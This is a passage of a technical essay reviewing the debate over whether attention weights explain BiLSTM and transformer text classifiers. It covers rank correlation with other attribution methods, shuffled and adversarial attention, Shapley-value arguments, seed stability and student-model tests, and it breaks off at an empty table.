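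Tau may be a poor way to detect agreement about a handful of tokens among almost two thousand, and the Diabetes results may be an example. Jain and Wallace say that agreement is better on this dataset because a few tokens reliably indicate diabetes. But mean tau between attention weights and gradients is lower for the records with a diabetes code, which should contain those tokens, than for the records without one (0.38 against 0.47).

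Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, recommend Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two imaginary methods give "great" scores of 1.00 and 0.80, and both give the other six words scores between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99. For two real methods, both gradient-based and applied to a BiLSTM on IMDb, they report a tau of 0.28 and a Pearson correlation of 0.60. They did not include attention weights in this comparison.

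Another option is to weight tau so that pairs with more attention count more. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) does this to compare attention with mutual information, which here measures how much a hidden state reveals about the output. The weighted tau was 0.80 for a BiLSTM with one type of attention layer. The calculation averages the largest weight of every text, then the second largest, and so on. A high value therefore means that highly attended positions tend to be informative across the test set, not that any particular heat map is right. The comparison also uses hidden states, which may carry information from words other than those shaded on the map.

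### Whether the other measures agree with each other

Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected much of Jain and Wallace's argument, but they found the correlation experiments convincing and did not examine them further. However, disagreement with other measures counts against attention only if those measures are a good standard, and they are hardly a good standard if they contradict each other.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked whether they do. They compared attention with five newer methods of scoring words:

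- LIME masks random sets of words and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients at several steps between a blank input and the actual text.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same game-theoretic quantity, the Shapley value. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT.

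They applied these methods to Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM design and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. DistilBERT has several attention layers, so they used *attention rollout*, which multiplies the weights across layers to get one number per token. The table gives the range of mean tau values from the extended version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022). The last column leaves out the two pairs in which one method builds on the other.

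| Model and texts | Attention with the five methods | The five methods with each other |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.29 |

On DistilBERT, the other measures agree too little with each other to serve as a standard for attention. Kendall's tau between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, is only 0.04 on SST. On IMDb, attention rollout agrees with DeepLIFT better than Integrated Gradients does. Neely and colleagues got similar results with Pearson's correlation, so the choice of tau does not explain the low agreement.

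Neely and colleagues described two possibilities in their 2021 paper. If each prediction has one ideal ranking of words by importance, and methods are better the closer they come to it, then low agreement means that at most one of the tested methods can be good. If many rankings are equally valid, because each captures only a small part of what the model does, then methods can disagree and all be faithful. Either way, low agreement doesn't show that attention in particular is at fault. In 2022, they concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention.

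Neely and colleagues' own BiLSTM results don't support so strong a conclusion. For film reviews, the five methods agree fairly well with each other, but attention agrees with none of them. Some of this agreement may arise because several of the methods use gradients. But LIME does not, and its tau with the other four on IMDb is between 0.56 and 0.65. Neely and colleagues also think it unlikely that mostly unrelated methods would agree in error. For the kind of classifier that Jain and Wallace mainly studied, then, the newer methods confirm that attention ranks words differently from the other measures, at least over the full ranking. The methods agree less well for the BiLSTM on sentence pairs, and we can learn little about attention from the DistilBERT comparison.

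Low agreement can also come from how researchers run a method. LIME used 250 random samples per text in the 2021 paper and 1,000 in the 2022 paper. Between the two papers, its tau with Integrated Gradients for the BiLSTM rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on IMDb but fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on SST. Agreement also depends on the model. When Jukić and colleagues trained BiLSTMs with a penalty that keeps each hidden state close to its word's vector, the average tau between the scoring methods on SST rose from 0.50 to 0.68. Other kinds of explanation, like attention, therefore suffer when hidden states are hard to tell apart.

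*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that disagreement between methods is informative only if they calculate the same quantity. Attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out scores are different quantities, so there is good reason not to expect a tau near 1. Heat maps are still open to criticism, though, because someone who shades words by attention weight and calls the dark ones important is treating the weights as a measure of the words' effects, which is the interpretation Jain and Wallace tested.

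Neely and colleagues suggest that practitioners try several methods and have people judge whether the results match their intuitions about the task. This would test plausibility, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, cannot establish what the model used.

### Shapley values as a standard

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, look for a standard in theory instead. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players can be words, and the payoff some quality of the prediction, such as the classifier's confidence. If the words join the text one at a time, each changes the payoff by some amount, and a word's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order:

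$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \Delta_i(R)$$

Here $R$ is one of the $n!$ possible orders of the $n$ words, and $\Delta_i(R)$ is the change in the payoff from adding word $i$ to the words before it in that order. A word that never changes the payoff gets a value of zero, and two words that always have the same effect get the same value.

Leave-one-out importance can violate this standard badly. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and either word is enough for the classifier to predict "negative". Deleting just one leaves the output unchanged, so both have a leave-one-out importance of zero. If the payoff is 1 whenever at least one of them is present, each has a Shapley value of ½. Leave-one-out importance, one of Jain and Wallace's two measures, can therefore miss the words that matter when any one of them is enough for the prediction.

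Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that attention weights cannot be Shapley values if some positions receive more attention than others. They take the payoff to be the total attention that a group of positions gives out, because Shapley values add up to the total payoff. Every position that attends to others gives out attention totaling exactly 1, so it adds 1 to the payoff and should have a Shapley value of 1, however much attention it receives.

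The argument depends on that choice of payoff. If we define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores, then any scores, including attention weights, are Shapley values. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) use a definition of this kind in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* and call the result trivial.

They needed it because they had found a mistake in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof about *attention flow*. This method treats the attention weights in a transformer as the capacities of pipes between layers and calculates the largest possible flow through each token. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claimed that these flows are Shapley values for tokens in the same layer, because blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger and colleagues give a counterexample in which two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. The flow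 that one token adds then depends on whether the other is already included.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, also found that the largest flow can often take several routes, so a token's share of it is not well defined. They add a term that makes the solution unique and prove that the new flows are Shapley values, but their payoff is again a sum of flows. Masking the tokens ranked highest by flows based on attention alone lowered the predicted label's probability somewhat more than masking those ranked highest by raw attention weights on four datasets, and slightly less on IMDb. A version that multiplied the weights by their gradients did better on all five. Both versions have the same Shapley guarantee, so it cannot explain the improvement.

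### Using saliency methods instead

Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers should first say what an explanation is for and who will use it. Many of the papers they discuss aim to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. They see no good argument for using attention in that case. *Saliency methods*, which score input words by their relevance to an output, typically take into account the whole computation from the word vectors to the prediction. An attention weight describes only one step of that computation, and the encoder may already have combined several words before that step. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since computing gradients takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

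This argument is stronger than the correlation results because it does not require any saliency method to be the correct standard. A developer still has to choose a method, however, and Bastings and Filippova decline to endorse one. The choice may matter little for a BiLSTM that classifies film reviews, but Neely and colleagues' results suggest that for DistilBERT it largely determines which words rank highest. Bastings and Filippova also warn that deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange and not because the word was important. Also, no list of scores for single words can fully describe how a deep network combined them.

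They accept that attention may be useful for other purposes. One study they cite trained attention to match the words that people had marked as reasons, and the resulting highlights helped users complete a task faster. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) defend the wider effort to explain predictions with attention. Models learn the weights anyway, the survey argues, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations without additional tools. That is a reason to try to make attention faithful, but it doesn't show whether the attention in an existing classifier is faithful.

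## Changing the attention weights of a trained classifier

Jain and Wallace's second requirement was that different attention weights should produce a different prediction. They tested this on trained classifiers by changing only the attention weights, which multiply the hidden states, and keeping the text, the hidden states and the output layer the same. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged.

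### Shuffling the weights

For every text in the test set, Jain and Wallace

1. ran the classifier and recorded its hidden states, attention weights and output,
2. assigned the same weights to the positions in a random order,
3. added up the hidden states with the shuffled weights, ran the output layer again and measured the TVD from the original output, and
4. repeated steps 2 and 3 until they had 100 shuffles, then took the median of the 100 distances.

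Shuffling the attention weights keeps them exactly as concentrated and changes only which tokens they fall on. In a 179-token review, the largest weight stays on the same token in only about one shuffle in 179. If the weights are nearly equal, shuffling them can hardly change the prediction, so a small median change in the prediction means little for such a text. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change against the largest weight in each text.

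They found many texts with a large maximum weight but a tiny median change in output. One is the negative film review in which attention peaks at "waste". The classifier gives it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and at least half the shuffles change that by 0.006 or less, although a reader of the heat map would conclude that "waste" determined the prediction.

The Diabetes dataset was the clearest exception. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot for records that the classifier labeled as diabetic. Jain and Wallace again point to the few tokens that reliably indicate diabetes, and suggest that the predicted probability drops when those tokens lose attention. This sensitivity was not apparent from the tau values.

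The median can miss large changes in the prediction, because it describes what happens when the peak lands on a typical position. It could be close to zero even if moving the peak to any of a third of the positions would reverse the prediction.

### Searching for a different distribution

Shuffling shows what usually happens when the peak moves. Jain and Wallace also searched for *adversarial attention*, weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones while barely changing the prediction. They let the prediction change by a TVD of at most $\epsilon = 0.01$ for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes to many possible answers can add up to a large distance.

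For each text, they looked for $k$ alternative distributions at once by maximizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{JSD}[a^{(i)}, a] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}[a^{(i)}, a^{(j)}]$$

where $a$ is the classifier's own distribution and $a^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th alternative. The first sum rewards distance from the classifier's own weights. The second rewards distance between the alternatives, so that the search does not return the same one $k$ times.

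In practice, Jain and Wallace replaced the strict limit on the TVD with a penalty,

$$\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\ \text{TVD}_i - \epsilon)$$

with $\lambda = 500$. (They print a plus sign in front of the penalty. This is presumably a slip, because adding it to a quantity that is being maximized would reward large changes in the output.) After the search, they ignored any alternative that still exceeded the tolerance and recorded the largest JSD among the rest. They suggest that this number could also serve as a measure of how reliable a particular heat map is.

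For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69. In the "waste" review, the alternative weights fall mainly on "was" and the output is still 0.01. In the examples that Jain and Wallace print from SST, IMDb, 20 Newsgroups and AG News, the output changes by 0.001 to 0.006.

They expected sharply peaked attention to be harder to replace. The results showed only a weak trend in that direction, and every dataset had many texts with a high maximum weight and a very different alternative. In short texts, the JSD itself works against the trend, because peaked attention allows alternatives that are further away. If four words share the attention equally, no alternative can be further away than 0.38, because every alternative overlaps with the original. For the peaked weights in "the film was dull", the limit is 0.64.

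Diabetes was again the exception. The search found only similar distributions for diabetic records but very different ones for the other records.

### Why the peak can move without changing the prediction

Sun and Lu write a two-class classifier's score as the weighted sum of the pushes, $s = \sum_t a_t s_t$. This formula also limits how far the score can move when the weights change. (The derivation and the calculations based on it are the present author's own.)

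Let $b_t$ be the new weights. The score changes by

$$\sum_t (b_t - a_t)\, s_t$$

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so whatever some positions gain, others lose. Call the total amount that moves $D$. It equals the total variation distance between the two attention distributions. The largest possible increase occurs when all of $D$ moves from the position with the lowest push to the position with the highest, and the largest possible decrease when it moves the other way. Therefore

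$$\lvert \text{change in score} \rvert \le D \times (s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

The second factor does not contain the attention weights. If every position would affect the prediction about equally for the same attention weight, moving even 90 percent of the attention barely changes the prediction.

The attention weights for "the film was dull" are the same as before (0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.90). Swapping the weights of "the" and "dull" moves 0.88 of the attention from "dull" to "the". The table compares two classifiers that produce the original weights but have different pushes.

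| | Only "dull" pushes hard | All positions push hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes of the four positions | 0, 0.2, 0, −4 | −2.9, −3.1, −3.0, −3.2 |
| Probability of "positive" before the swap | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| Probability of "positive" after the swap | 0.48 | 0.051 |
| Limit on the change in score | 3.70 | 0.26 |
| Actual change in score | 3.52 | 0.26 |
| Median TVD over all 24 orders of the weights | 0.44 | 0.005 |
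| Largest JSD with a TVD of at most 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The heat map is the same in both cases, with "dull" almost black. In the first case, the swap turns a confident prediction into an uncertain one, and any distribution that keeps the output within 0.01 of its original value must leave at least 82 percent of the attention on "dull". In the second case, moving all the attention to "was" would raise the output only from 0.040 to 0.047.

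Shading each word by its contribution, the weight times the push, would hardly help distinguish the two cases, because "dull" supplies nearly all of the score in the first and 90 percent in the second. The difference is visible only in the pushes before they are multiplied by the weights.

The diabetic records probably resemble the first case. If only a few tokens push the score strongly towards "diabetes", moving attention away from them changes the score a lot. The record of a patient without diabetes has no equivalent tokens, because the evidence is the absence of any sign of the disease. All its positions may push the score mildly towards "no diabetes", so it matters little which of them get the attention. If so, a dark word on the record's heat map is a poor guide to why the classifier found no diabetes.

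#### Many distributions, but not always distant ones

In a long text, many distributions give exactly the same score. The $n$ weights of a distribution over $n$ tokens only have to satisfy two equations, one that makes them add up to 1 and one that makes them produce the given score. That leaves $n - 2$ independent ways to vary the weights, or 177 for an average IMDb review, as long as no weight becomes negative.

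All the attention can be placed on two words without changing the classifier's score $s$. If $s_i$ is the score when position $i$ holds all the attention, and $s_i < s < s_j$, then giving $i$ a weight of $(s_j - s)/(s_j - s_i)$ and $j$ the rest yields exactly $s$. In a 179-token review where 20 positions have scores above $s$ and 159 have scores below it, this works for 3,180 different pairs of words.

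However, many of these distributions may be similar to the original. In the first case in the table, infinitely many distributions give exactly the original score, but all of them put about 90 percent or more of the attention on "dull". An alternative can give no attention to the most attended word only if the other positions can produce the score on their own. For a negative prediction, at least one of those positions must push the score towards "negative" about as strongly as the original weighted total does.

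An adversarial search may succeed by finding just one other position whose hidden state supports the label strongly enough. But shuffling the attention weights of a sharply peaked text has little median effect only if about half the positions produce nearly the same output when they receive the peak. The shuffles are therefore better evidence that support for the label is spread over the hidden states, although the adversarial maps look more striking.

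#### Confident predictions hide changes

The pushes may be somewhat less similar than the small TVDs suggest. The output layer squeezes scores into probabilities, so when the classifier is already confident, a fairly large change in the score changes the output only slightly.

| Original probability | Increase in score that adds 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 |

At a probability of 0.01, a decrease in the score can never violate the tolerance, because the probability cannot fall below zero. The search is therefore much easier for confident predictions. In the "waste" review, a rise of 0.006 in the probability corresponds to a rise of about 0.5 in the score, which is too little to threaten the prediction. Comparing scores as well as probabilities would show how much of the stability comes from words having similar effects on the score and how much from the classifier's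 confidence.

### What shuffling does to accuracy

Even when the median is near zero in most texts, predictions can still be wrong in some of them. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) repeated the shuffling test and also measured accuracy. They included Yelp reviews and tasks in which the classifier reads two texts. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in the CNN task, it answers questions about news articles.

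| Dataset | Input | Accuracy (%) | Change after shuffling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | one text | 83.4 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | one text | 90.7 | −5.1 |
| AG News | one text | 96.4 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | one text | 66.7 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | two texts | 75.7 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | two texts | 61.1 | −27.6 |
| CNN | two texts | 63.4 | −54.8 |

For single texts, the median change in the output was small even when the largest weight was between 0.75 and 1. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that altering the weights has little effect on text classification. That is fair for SST and AG News, but on IMDb the share of wrong answers rose from 9.3 to 14.4 percent. Random weights had a similar effect, lowering accuracy by 6.4 points on IMDb and 0.9 on SST. So the position of the peak matters more for some reviews than for others, and a single conclusion about a whole dataset hides this difference.

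Vashishth and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast between one and two texts. They argue that when a classifier reads only one text, its attention layer is a *gating unit*, a part of a network that scales each piece of information up or down before passing it on, and its weights don't reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. The comparison with a gating unit no longer holds when there are two texts, because the weights also depend on the second text.

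A gate can still determine the prediction, as it does in the first case in the earlier table, where it lets through mostly the hidden state at "dull". The design of the two-text classifiers explains the contrast more directly than calling the weights a gate. The output layer receives only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states, so the second text can influence the answer only through the attention weights. Shuffling the weights destroys the information they carry about the second text, and accuracy falls to 34.7 percent on SNLI and 33.5 percent on MultiNLI, about what a classifier would get by guessing among three answers. These drops show that the weights are necessary in such a design, but not that the darkest words on a heat map are the reason for the answer.

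Vashishth and colleagues also had people judge heat maps. They mixed 100 IMDb reviews that had their original weights with 100 whose weights had been shuffled, and asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. They did the same for bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories with questions.

| Task and weights | Predictions correct (%) | Top words judged relevant (%) |
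|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original | 91 | 84 |
| IMDb, shuffled | 84 | 12 |
| bAbI, original | 98 | 98.5 |
| bAbI, shuffled | 24 | 22 |

On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights made most heat maps look like nonsense but left most predictions correct. The original maps were therefore plausible, but the classifier could usually predict correctly without plausible maps. On bAbI, shuffling reduced both plausibility and accuracy.

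### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Jain and Wallace regard an adversarial distribution as an equally good explanation of the same output. They argue that if one heat map attributes a negative prediction to "waste" and another attributes it to "was", the two words cannot both be responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this argument for several reasons.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first objects that attention weights are not free to take any value. The model computes them from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Attention looked like an explanation because the model had learned to attend to certain words, and replacing the weights by hand removes that connection. The paper would accept alternative weights only if a trained model produced them, so it goes on to train such models.

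This objection holds if we want to know whether the classifier could have given the review a different heat map, because weights that no attention layer ever computed can't show that. It doesn't apply if we want to know whether the output depended on the location of the peak. We can test that directly by moving the peak, even though the classifier would never have moved it. This also isolates the effect of attention better than deleting a word does, because the text and the hidden states stay intact.

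Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which gave the search so much freedom that its success is unsurprising. Their example is a review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". Jain and Wallace's method can put all the attention on one arbitrary token of this phrase and keep the predicted probability of "positive" above 0.998. A model that had to produce alternative weights for all texts with one set of parameters still gave several tokens attention weights above 0.1.

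Pruthi and colleagues (2019) make a similar criticism in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They argue that a search over a practically infinite set of weights is bound to find some that give the same prediction, and that nobody would rely on a heat map the model does not produce.

The number of free weights explains why alternatives exist, but not why they can differ so much from the original. As the first case in the table shows, infinitely many alternatives can highlight the same word. Jain and Wallace often found alternatives near the maximum JSD, which means that positions with little or no attention could have produced the output by themselves. This is a property of the hidden states, and it would hold even if no model ever attended to those positions.

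The separate searches exaggerate how freely a whole classifier could redirect its attention. Jain and Wallace also gave no baseline for how much attention normally varies, for example between two classifiers trained from different random starting values. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that without a baseline, it is hard to say how unusual a JSD of 0.5 is.

Some adversarial maps are less damaging than their JSD suggests because they move attention to a position with the same word. One of Jain and Wallace's bAbI examples asks where Sandra is. The word "garden" occurs twice in the story, once for John going there and once for Sandra. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in the question-answering examples, the adversarial attention moves to another occurrence of the correct word. The JSD compares weights position by position, so it is large even though both maps highlight the same answer.

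#### An explanation or the explanation

The deeper disagreement is over Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention offers *an* explanation and not *the* explanation. They say that if an explanation only has to be plausible, requiring it to be the only one is invalid, and researchers should ask people to judge the heat maps.

They concede more when an explanation has to be faithful. They write that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, analysing attention does not show how the model gets from input to output. They add that the existence of adversarial distributions should make anyone looking for one true interpretation cautious. So on faithfulness, which was Jain and Wallace's concern, the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

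In the final version of their paper, Jain and Wallace concede in turn that the adversarial weights may be unlikely given the parameters of the attention layer, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. They distinguish *sufficient* explanations, which give enough evidence to justify the prediction, from *exhaustive* ones, which give all of it. For a review that contains both "dull" and "boring", a map that highlights only "dull" can be sufficient but is not exhaustive. They maintain that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations, but accept that others may be satisfied with a sufficient one.

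Asking only for a sufficient explanation justifies some heat maps but not all. It justifies the map for the review with "dull" and "boring" if the other words have only weak effects, because the map then highlights one of two positions that could each have determined the prediction. In the second case in the table, every position is sufficient, including the one at "the". A map that highlights "dull" is then true but uninformative, because highlighting any other word would also give a sufficient explanation.

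Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) reviewed the dispute in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, and summarized an earlier reply from Jain's side. Jain's side had accepted that the weights belong to a trained attention model and that a prediction can have several valid causes. They asked why, in that case, researchers print heat maps for a handful of examples, and whether attention reveals which of the possible causes the model used.

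The heat map correctly describes part of the classifier's calculation. When the classifier processed "the film was dull", 90 percent of the weighted sum came from the fourth hidden state, and an alternative map with "was" in black would misdescribe that calculation. But the map may not explain the prediction, which might have been the same wherever the attention went. Similarly, if a company pays a bill from one of two accounts that each hold enough money, the bank statement correctly records which account the money came from, but it doesn't show that the company needed that account to pay. Readers of a heat map usually want to know what the prediction depended on, and they can't learn that from the weights alone.

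The same example shows the flaw in the argument about "waste" and "was". Two hidden states can each be enough for a negative prediction, so it is not contradictory to say that either could have produced it. But it is a mistake to infer from the dark shading of "waste" that the prediction needed that word.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, take a position between the two sides. They agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that a model is not necessarily worse if its prediction stays the same when the weights are changed, since training is unlikely to lead the model to those other weights. But they count it in favour of interpretability if the prediction changes, because fewer explanations are then compatible with the model. This fits the example, where only the classifier whose output changes after the swap has a heat map that identifies what the output depended on.

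### Which conclusions survive

Jain and Wallace's narrower conclusion holds despite the objections. A BiLSTM classifier that reads a single text may give most of its attention to a word that its prediction does not depend on. The shuffling experiment supports this without any adversarial search, and Vashishth and colleagues reproduced that experiment. The limit on the change in score explains how this can happen. The conclusion does not depend on whether a trained model would ever produce the shuffled weights.

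An adversarial map does not explain the prediction as well as the original does, because the classifier did not compute its output with the adversarial weights. The experiments also do not justify the general claim that attention is not explanation. For diabetic records, changing the weights did change the prediction, as one would expect if the map were faithful. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM classifiers can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that whether it is depends on the dataset and the model.

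For the simple design in this dispute, a developer can check an individual heat map without an adversarial search by computing the push of each position, which takes one dot product. If the most attended position pushes much harder towards the predicted label than the others, the prediction depended on attending there. If the pushes are all similar, the peak in attention made little difference. But each push is computed from a hidden state, so even when one position stands out, part of its push may come from words elsewhere in the text.

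## Training classifiers to attend elsewhere

Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, and no attention layer had computed those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole classifiers with the same BiLSTM design and the same six datasets. In a talk about their paper, they gave three requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation. A classifier should need attention to perform well, it should be hard to train a classifier with different attention but similar predictions, and the weights should help a model that reads each word without context.

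### Equal weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the classifiers need attention by freezing the attention weights at equal values and training the rest of the network as usual. The output layer therefore receives a plain average of the hidden states. The middle columns of the table give their F1 scores. The last column comes from *Staying True to Your Word*, in which Tutek and Šnajder trained similar classifiers with ordinary attention and switched to equal weights only after training.

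| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, trained with equal weights | Loss | Loss if equal weights replace learned ones after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 falls to 0 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

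Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their other experiments. They kept SST as a borderline case, although it loses only 0.001 more than 20 Newsgroups.

The last column weakens the case for dropping 20 Newsgroups. A BiLSTM can learn to separate baseball from hockey posts without attention, but if it has learned to use attention, its F1 score falls by almost 0.1 when the learned weights are removed. Training with equal weights forces the encoder to produce hidden states whose average is informative, which training with attention does not require. So the equal-weights test shows whether the task requires attention, not whether a particular classifier relies on it.

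### Different random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter next measured how much attention varies when classifiers are not trained to make it differ. They trained eight more classifiers with different random seeds, which set the parameters' starting values, and compared their attention distributions with the original ones.

On SST, the distributions were surprisingly similar. On Diabetes, the records without a diabetes code got fairly arbitrary distributions even in ordinary training, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for them. But the heat map of such a record is still unreliable, because much of what it highlights depends on the random seed.

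Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, ran a larger comparison with ten seeds per model. On average, 40 to 60 percent of the most important words differed between seeds, and attention was again least stable on Diabetes. Gradient importance and LIME scores varied similarly. This suggests that the classifiers had learned to use different words, in which case faithful heat maps should differ too. Variation between seeds is a reason not to assume that one classifier's map shows how classifiers solve the task in general, but it doesn't show that the map is wrong about that classifier.

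A stable attention map can still be wrong. *SEAT* (2022) found that ordinary attention was unstable across seeds and proposed a more stable replacement. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake speech, found that attention maps were numerically stable under two test conditions but found evidence that they were faithful under only one. Under that condition, the correlation between attention and the measured effect of each component was 0.62. Under the other, it was −0.28 and not statistically significant, and removing a component that consistently received attention reduced the error.

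### Attention weights as guides for a simpler model

In the third experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the classifier's weights in a simpler model, which replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that transforms each word's vector separately. For each text, they multiplied the transformed vectors by a fixed set of weights, both in training and in testing. With the LSTM's weights for "the film was dull", the simpler model would give 90 percent of the total weight to a vector computed from "dull" alone.

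They compared the LSTM's weights with equal weights and with weights that the simpler model learned for itself. These are the F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The LSTM's weights were the best guide on all four datasets. On IMDb, the model guided by them did about as well as the LSTM, which scored 0.902. The advantage on SST was 0.007, or roughly a dozen of the 1,725 test sentences, which is too small to mean much. The other results are good evidence that the LSTM's attention isn't arbitrary.

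#### Faithfulness or useful words

The guide test can't show whether the LSTM depended on the words it attended to. In the previous section, two classifiers gave "the film was dull" identical weights, but only one needed the peak at "dull". Two classifiers with identical attention on every text would get the same score on the guide test, because the simpler model receives only their attention weights.

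Faithful attention weights can also fail to help a model that reads each word separately. Suppose an LSTM carries the evidence from "dull" to the hidden state at "was", attends to that state and depends on it for its prediction. The weights correctly identify the hidden state that mattered, but they would make the word-by-word model focus on "was", which doesn't indicate the review's sentiment.

The test also scores the simpler model against the true labels, not the LSTM's predictions. If the LSTM makes a mistake because it attends to a misleading word, a map that accurately shows this will probably lower the score. The test therefore measures how useful the selected words are for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly conclude that the weights encode a kind of word importance "which is not model-dependent".

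The score may be too high even as a measure of useful words. The simpler model cannot use context, but the LSTM processes the whole text before computing the weights, so the weights can pass on some of what it learned. In an extreme case, all the weight could fall on a full stop in every positive review and on a comma in every negative one. The simpler model would quickly learn to predict the label from the punctuation mark. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) found that attention weights can carry extra information of this kind, which later layers use in addition to the highlighted content.

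Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, designed a test that avoids such leaks. A *student* model learns to predict the outputs of a *teacher* model, and it sees the teacher's explanations during training but not during testing. The teacher was BERT, a transformer, trained on IMDb, and each explanation marked 10 percent of a review's tokens. With 1,000 training reviews, one type of student matched the teacher on this share of new reviews:

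| Explanation during training | Agreement with the teacher (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 |
| First tokens if positive, next tokens if negative | 82.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 |
| Attention | 93.9 |

Attention also ranked first or close to first with other students, including a BiLSTM without an attention layer. The explanation in the third row reveals the label, but the students couldn't benefit from this because they didn't have the explanation during the test.

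This is closer to a test of faithfulness, since it scores the student on how well it predicts the teacher's output. But the teacher classified 93.5 percent of the test reviews correctly, so an explanation that only marks opinion words would help a student predict both the true label and the teacher's output. When Pruthi and colleagues ran the test with people, they chose the reviews so that the teacher had misclassified half of them. Participants correctly predicted 69 percent of the teacher's outputs after seeing attention and 75 percent after seeing random words, but the difference was not statistically significant with ten people per group.

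Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared a test that trains student models with one in which a judge model reads the explanation while predicting the answer. For explanations that list important words, gains with the judge did not carry over to the trained students. A score can therefore depend on whether the explanation is available during prediction, as it is in the guide test.

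### One adversary for a whole dataset

In their fourth experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary with the same design as the original classifier. It had to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere, using one set of parameters for every text. For each text, the loss is

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) - \lambda\,\text{KL}[a' \parallel a]$$

where $\hat{y}'$ and $a'$ are the adversary's output and attention distribution, and $\hat{y}$ and $a$ are the original's. The first term penalizes different predictions and the second rewards different attention. A larger $\lambda$ makes the adversary accept a worse imitation in exchange for more distant attention. The true labels play no part.

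For each dataset, the table gives the adversary with the best F1 score among those whose average JSD from the original attention was above 0.4. The last column is for a model trained only to imitate the predictions ($\lambda = 0$).

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | F1 | Average JSD | Average TVD | TVD with $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
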